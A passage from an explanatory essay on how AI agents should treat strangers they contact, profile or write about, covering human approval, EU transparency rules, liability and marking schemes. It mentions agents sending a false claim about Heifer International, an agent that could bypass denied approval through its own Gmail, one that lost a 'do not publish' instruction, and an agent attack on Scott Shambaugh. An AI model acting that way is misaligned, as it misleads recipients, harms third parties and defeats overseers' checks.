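Whether contact is bulk depends on why the recipients were chosen, rather than on a fixed number of messages. A tenant's agent may write to 30 landlords who have each advertised a flat that suits her, because each of them asked for enquiries. Sending 30 letters to names from a local directory is bulk contact, because nobody had a reason to choose those people. Even well-chosen enquiries can overwhelm a landlord when thousands of users want the same flat. Only the operator can foresee this, and it could limit how many messages its agents send to one address in a day.

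Reading and profiling share a row because reading gradually turns into profiling. An agent that reads 300 public pages about one man produces a profile that none of those pages contained. Often the agent does not need that much information. In an example from the AEPD, an organisation wants to know whether an employee is on the guest list for an event. It could download the whole list, including every other guest's name, or ask the organiser about that one employee.

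Agents are most likely to make accidental mistakes when they disclose information. The Spanish guidance recommends a security rule, the "Rule of 2", that engineers first wrote for browsers. Without supervision, an agent may combine at most two of three things: reading unchecked material from outsiders, having access to sensitive information, and acting automatically. Matt Robb's agent combined all three. It read messages from any buyer, had his home address, and could answer without him once he had clicked "always allow". The AEPD calls the rule a minimum, since an agent that follows it can still give a friend's diagnosis to the wrong person.

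### A person who approves each approach

With human approval, someone on the sender's side reads a message to a stranger and can stop it. This is neither opt-in nor opt-out, because the recipient has not agreed and nobody waits for her to object.

AI Village, the experiment whose agents enraged Rob Pike, says its agents must now use a tool called "request outreach approval" before they contact a real person or post on a website meant for humans. The agent submits the recipient's name and the text, and staff approve the request only if the message should provide "substantial value to the human recipient". The team introduced the rule after it saw that agents often overestimated how much people would gain from hearing from them, or did not consider it at all. Agents need no approval to reply to someone who wrote first, or to contact AI systems outside the project.

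The test rightly depends on what the person affected would gain. Most approval prompts, including Muse's, check whether the user wants the agent to go ahead, which she usually does. A reviewer who had to say what Pike would gain from a machine's thanks would probably have stopped that email. The test also requires "substantial value", so a pleasant but pointless note would fail even if it were harmless.

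Sage's staff are still only guessing what a stranger would welcome, and their approval gives them no extra right to her time. A guess is acceptable for one polite email, which needs no consent anyway, but it would not be acceptable for publishing her private messages, however sure the staff were that she would be pleased.

The exemption for replies is sensible, but the one for outside AI systems is harder to defend. Another agent usually has a person behind it, who may read the message or pay for the computing that answers it. The rule also depends on the agent's cooperation. When the staff deny a request, the system tells the agent not to make contact, but the agent could still send the message from its own Gmail account. A stricter design would let the agent write only drafts and require a person to send them.

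The Apache Software Foundation, which supports many open-source projects, is considering something close to this. Its *AI Agents and AGENTS.md Files (Draft)* offers projects a set of instructions for coding agents, beginning with "Do not publish." The agent must put its work in a drafts folder and say that a person has to send it. The draft argues that telling humans to review does not stop an agent from posting, but telling the agent not to post does. That is too confident, since Summer Yue's agent lost this kind of instruction. Withholding the publishing account's password from the agent would be safer.

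### Who checks the approver, and whether approval scales

The approver is usually the user, or an employee of the company that wants the message sent. According to the AEPD, an effective reviewer needs training, the relevant information, enough time for each decision, freedom from pressure and the authority to change the outcome. The reviewer must also resist automation bias, the habit of trusting whatever a machine proposes. The regulator suggests a second reviewer for decisions that greatly affect people's rights.

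Information is the hardest of these to supply. Jenkins and colleagues warn that a supervisor may see only an agent's final output when the important event happened earlier, for example in a search or a task the agent passed to another agent. In the case of the AI Village emails to charities, a reviewer who read only the message would have seen a polite note saying that Heifer International had adopted the agents' tool. To catch the falsehood, the reviewer would have needed Heifer's reply, which was a refusal.

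An approver can also approve an agent's work without reading it. The Apache Software Foundation warns its projects that if they merge agents' work without reviewing it, they have "the paperwork and not the protection".

Approval restores some of the effort that used to limit how many strangers people wrote to. At a minute each, a thousand approvals take nearly 17 hours. That would make an individual think about whom to include, but a company could hire someone to give the approvals.

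Central review of the kind AI Village uses would be expensive for a mass product. If 4 million users each had an agent write to one stranger a week, and reviewers spent a minute on each message, the work would take about 67,000 hours a week, or some 1,700 full-time staff. Users approving their own messages would each spend only a minute a week, so approval scales easily only when the people approving a message are the ones who want it sent.

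An operator could check those users by sampling their messages. Reviewing one approved message in a hundred would take about 17 full-time staff, and the operator could focus on users who approve long messages within two seconds. But its staff would be reading private messages. Counting how many recipients tell each user's agent to stop would intrude less, but it would miss most people who dislike a message, because they never reply.

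### What a third party can find out

A person who isn't asked in advance needs at least to learn what happened and have some way to dispute it. Shi and DiFranzo's survey of 63 sources found only one clear way to challenge an agent's action. Thirty of the sources clearly recognised that agents affect people other than their users, 15 did so in part, and 18 were unclear. This recognition rarely led to notice, standing (a recognised right to complain), or a procedure for challenging the act.

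The sample was 46 research papers and 17 other documents, such as technical documentation and governance frameworks, all from 2020 or later. Each had to describe a system that could do more than produce a single reply, in enough detail to assess at least two of its controls. One main coder marked each feature as present, partial, unclear, absent or not applicable, and no second person independently repeated the coding. The coding had a category for ways to challenge an act but none for notice, so the finding about notice is the researchers' interpretation of the sources, not a count.

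The study therefore shows what people write about agents, not how products behave. None of the 46 papers described a complaints procedure, which is unsurprising because there is little reason to include one in a paper about how well an agent books flights. The other 17 documents are a better test, though a small one. Only one of them described a clear way to challenge a decision, and it was about AI design in general, not agents.

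Shi and DiFranzo give the example of a booking agent that cancels another passenger's travel. The company may have a log of every step, but the passenger knows only that she has lost her seat. They propose that she be able to see the action that involved her, the authority the agent claimed, the company responsible and how to seek a correction, with a reference number to quote. An agent's email could give this information in one line at the bottom.

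### What binds agents now

The right to object under European data protection law helps only people who know that a company holds data about them. On December 4, 2026, Ireland's Data Protection Commission, which supervises several of the largest technology companies for the EU, warned in its *DPC statement on AI agents* that people who write to someone with an agent "are likely to have no knowledge" that it can read their messages.

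Several companies had planned to train their models on private messages that their agents could reach, but promised not to after the Data Protection Commission told them this would breach the GDPR. The regulator effectively banned this use instead of choosing an opt-in or opt-out rule. A ban protects a user's friend who has never heard of the agent, whereas an opt-out would not, and an opt-in might have let the user agree on the friend's behalf. The commission's statement covers only training, and the regulator is still examining other questions about agents.

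Since August 2, 2026, Article 50 of the EU's AI Act has required companies that provide AI systems to design them so that people know when they are dealing with one. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) apply this to agents that book, negotiate, buy or handle correspondence. Such an agent should disclose that it is artificial and whom it is acting for. If the provider cannot tell in advance whether an agent will interact with a person, the agent should identify itself wherever such an interaction is reasonably likely.

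The guidelines are not binding, and the EU's highest court may read the law differently. Commenting on an earlier draft, Conventus Law pointed out that the AI Act itself never uses the word "agent". It also saw a shift from disclosure when contact with a person is certain to disclosure when it is plausible, which matters most for agents that browse, schedule or approach strangers.

The European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act* explains that the law exempts people who use AI for purely personal purposes. But providers must make their agents identify themselves. If Robb had sold his keyboard in Dublin, he would have had no duty to the buyer under the AI Act, but Meta would have had to design Muse to tell the buyer it was an AI. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover. The rule doesn't give the buyer a veto over the use of an agent, but he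 can walk away once he knows he is dealing with one.

According to the guidelines, a message needs no disclosure if a person has properly reviewed it and sent it as the one really conducting the conversation. It isn't enough that someone could step in. This is reasonable, but operators benefit from having people click "approve", and regulators have to find out whether those people read the messages.

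Other guidance is arriving quickly. Egemenoglu's *Approaches of Turkish and International Authorities to Agentic AI* lists papers that four data protection authorities published between November 2025 and March 2026. Britain's regulator, the ICO, has since asked for evidence on agents, due by November 20, for a statutory code, according to Rijo (2026), in *UK ICO gives AI agent firms until November 20 to submit evidence*. One question is who counts as the controller. The ICO's *AdTech 3.0* (2026) covers how existing law applies to advertising agents and to agents that shop for consumers. Richard Nevinson of the ICO has said that "autonomy is not an excuse for poor compliance", according to Stan (2026), in *ICO secures data changes from 10 AI developers, turns to AI agents*.

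This guidance mostly addresses organisations, and the Spanish paper explicitly excludes agents that people use at home. US rules on spam and sales calls also apply to agents, but they cover advertising and artificial voices, not thank-you notes.

Model developers also have their own rules. The January 2026 version of Anthropic's constitution, which describes how its Claude models should behave, said that they should not harm or deceive third parties on a principal's behalf. OpenAI's Model Spec, a similar document, has said since September 2025 that its models should agree on the limits of a long task with the user and minimize unintended side effects, especially irreversible ones. A stranger cannot enforce either document, and OpenAI's rule calls for the user's agreement to the limits, not the stranger's.

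Both documents also tell models to treat instructions in outside material, such as an incoming email, as information and not as orders. This defends well against attackers who hide commands in messages, but it also means that a stranger's "stop" has no authority of its own. The agent has to infer that its principal would want it to comply, or comply out of general consideration for others. An operator can remove this doubt with a standing instruction to end contact after any refusal.

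### Names, lists and liability

A stranger who wants to refuse, complain or sue has to know that she is dealing with an agent and whose it is. Developers have their own reasons to tell her. In *Building Responsible AI Agents*, Melcher, Culp and Harned advise companies to make agents identify themselves to the platforms they visit and log the terms they accept, because platforms may otherwise block the agents.

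Naming the principal to every stranger can expose private matters, a problem the European guidelines do not resolve. A woman may want her agent to ask five solicitors about divorce before anyone in town knows she is considering it. A reference number would protect her better than a name. Like a car's number plate, it would let the operator trace a message to a user and reveal the user only when the law required it. Relying on the operator fails when a hobbyist is both user and operator, as in the attack on Scott Shambaugh. In that case, the company that hosts the agent or its email account would have to keep the record.

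Kadaboina proposes a more detailed record for dealings between agents. A service publishes its terms as separate machine-readable clauses. A visiting agent must respond to every clause, and disputing a clause blocks the functions that depend on it. Before each later action, the agent records which clause it considered, what it decided and why. These records are meant to show that the agent kept to the terms, not just that someone accepted them by clicking "I agree". But the agent writes the records itself, and it could report one thing and do another. A person whose only contact with the agent is an email also has no such terms to publish.

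A shared registry of refusals would spare people from telling each operator separately. For email, a reliable mark on agents' messages would provide much of the same benefit without a list. The recipient's mail provider could reject marked messages on her instructions, so there would be no circulating list of addresses for dishonest operators to exploit. She could also make exceptions. If the mark gave the message's purpose, a plumber could accept enquiries about jobs and refuse sales offers.

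A filter cannot stop an agent from keeping a file on someone or publishing a page about them. A registry for those acts would have to identify people by name, and because many people share a name, it would also need birth dates or addresses. The people most anxious to stay out of agents' files would therefore have to hand over the most data. Privacy signals sent with a request do not solve this either, because they express the wishes of the agent's user, not those of the person the file or page is about.

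Operators who ignore both marks and lists could be held liable. Melcher and colleagues describe how to divide liability among developers, platforms and users as an unresolved question. One answer is to let the stranger claim compensation from the operator, which could then recover the money from a user who had misused the agent. The operator is easier to find than the user, and it can change the agent for everyone after one bad case.

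Jenkins and colleagues note that the EU's revised product liability directive treats software as a product, so an injured person need not prove that the maker was careless. The directive applies to products that go on sale after December 9, 2026, and covers injury, damaged property and destroyed data, but not wasted time. For unwanted messages, a fixed sum per message makes more sense than requiring proof of loss, because nobody will go to court over two minutes of reading.

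The three proposals suit different acts. Marks work well for messages, because the recipient can act on them at once. Liability matters most for disclosure, because the data has already been shared by the time anyone could use a mark or a list. Liability can also support marking, since a much higher penalty for unmarked agents would discourage operators from leaving the mark off.

Strict liability might deter small operators while large ones just paid. A legislature could reduce that risk by tying the amount owed to the number of people an agent reached, so a hobbyist whose agent sent one foolish letter would owe very little.

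### The case for letting agents act

Complaints never reveal the benefits people miss because of caution. Someone can complain about an unwanted email, for example, but nobody complains about not getting a useful one. A regulator or operator that listens only to complaints will therefore make its rules too strict.

Strict rules may do the most harm to people who find it hard to approach strangers. A rich man can have his secretary write to ten specialists about his daughter's illness. An agent can do the same for a cleaner who works nights and struggles to write in English. If every clinic had to opt in before agents could contact it, the cleaner would lose this help, while the rich man would still have his secretary.

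This is a good argument against requiring opt-in for all first contact, and the table does not require it. The cleaner's ten letters are individual enquiries to clinics that invite patients. She would have to approve each one, which takes ten minutes and lets her see what the agent is telling strangers about her daughter. The argument is much weaker for a company that writes to 10,000 clinics in case one of them wants its software.

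Defenders of permissive rules also argue that requiring consent would limit competition. A shop with high prices has a strong reason to refuse agents that compare prices, and an established firm loses little from a rule that stops newcomers from writing to its customers. If agents needed every seller's consent, the sellers with the most to hide would be the first to refuse. The court in Amazon's dispute with Perplexity raised this worry when it wrote about consumer choice.

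That worry is strongest when the refusal comes from a dominant company and concerns prices it shows to everyone. A competition authority can limit such a company's right to refuse without affecting a plumber's right to be left alone. Permissive rules don't always help the smaller party, either. Amazon's "Buy for Me", for example, listed small shops without asking them.

The most serious objection to asking first is that it would restrict free expression. If an agent needed the consent of everyone it wrote about, a landlord could veto a tenant's account of the damp in her flat, and a politician could veto criticism. People can already publish such things without permission, and they should not lose that freedom by using an agent to write them.

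For this reason, the table's requirement is a human check before publication, not the subject's consent. The check takes a tenant with a true story a few minutes, and it might also have stopped the attack on Shambaugh. The landlord has no say over what the tenant publishes, but she has read the page and can answer for it. If the page is false, he can demand a correction or sue her, as he could if she had written it herself.
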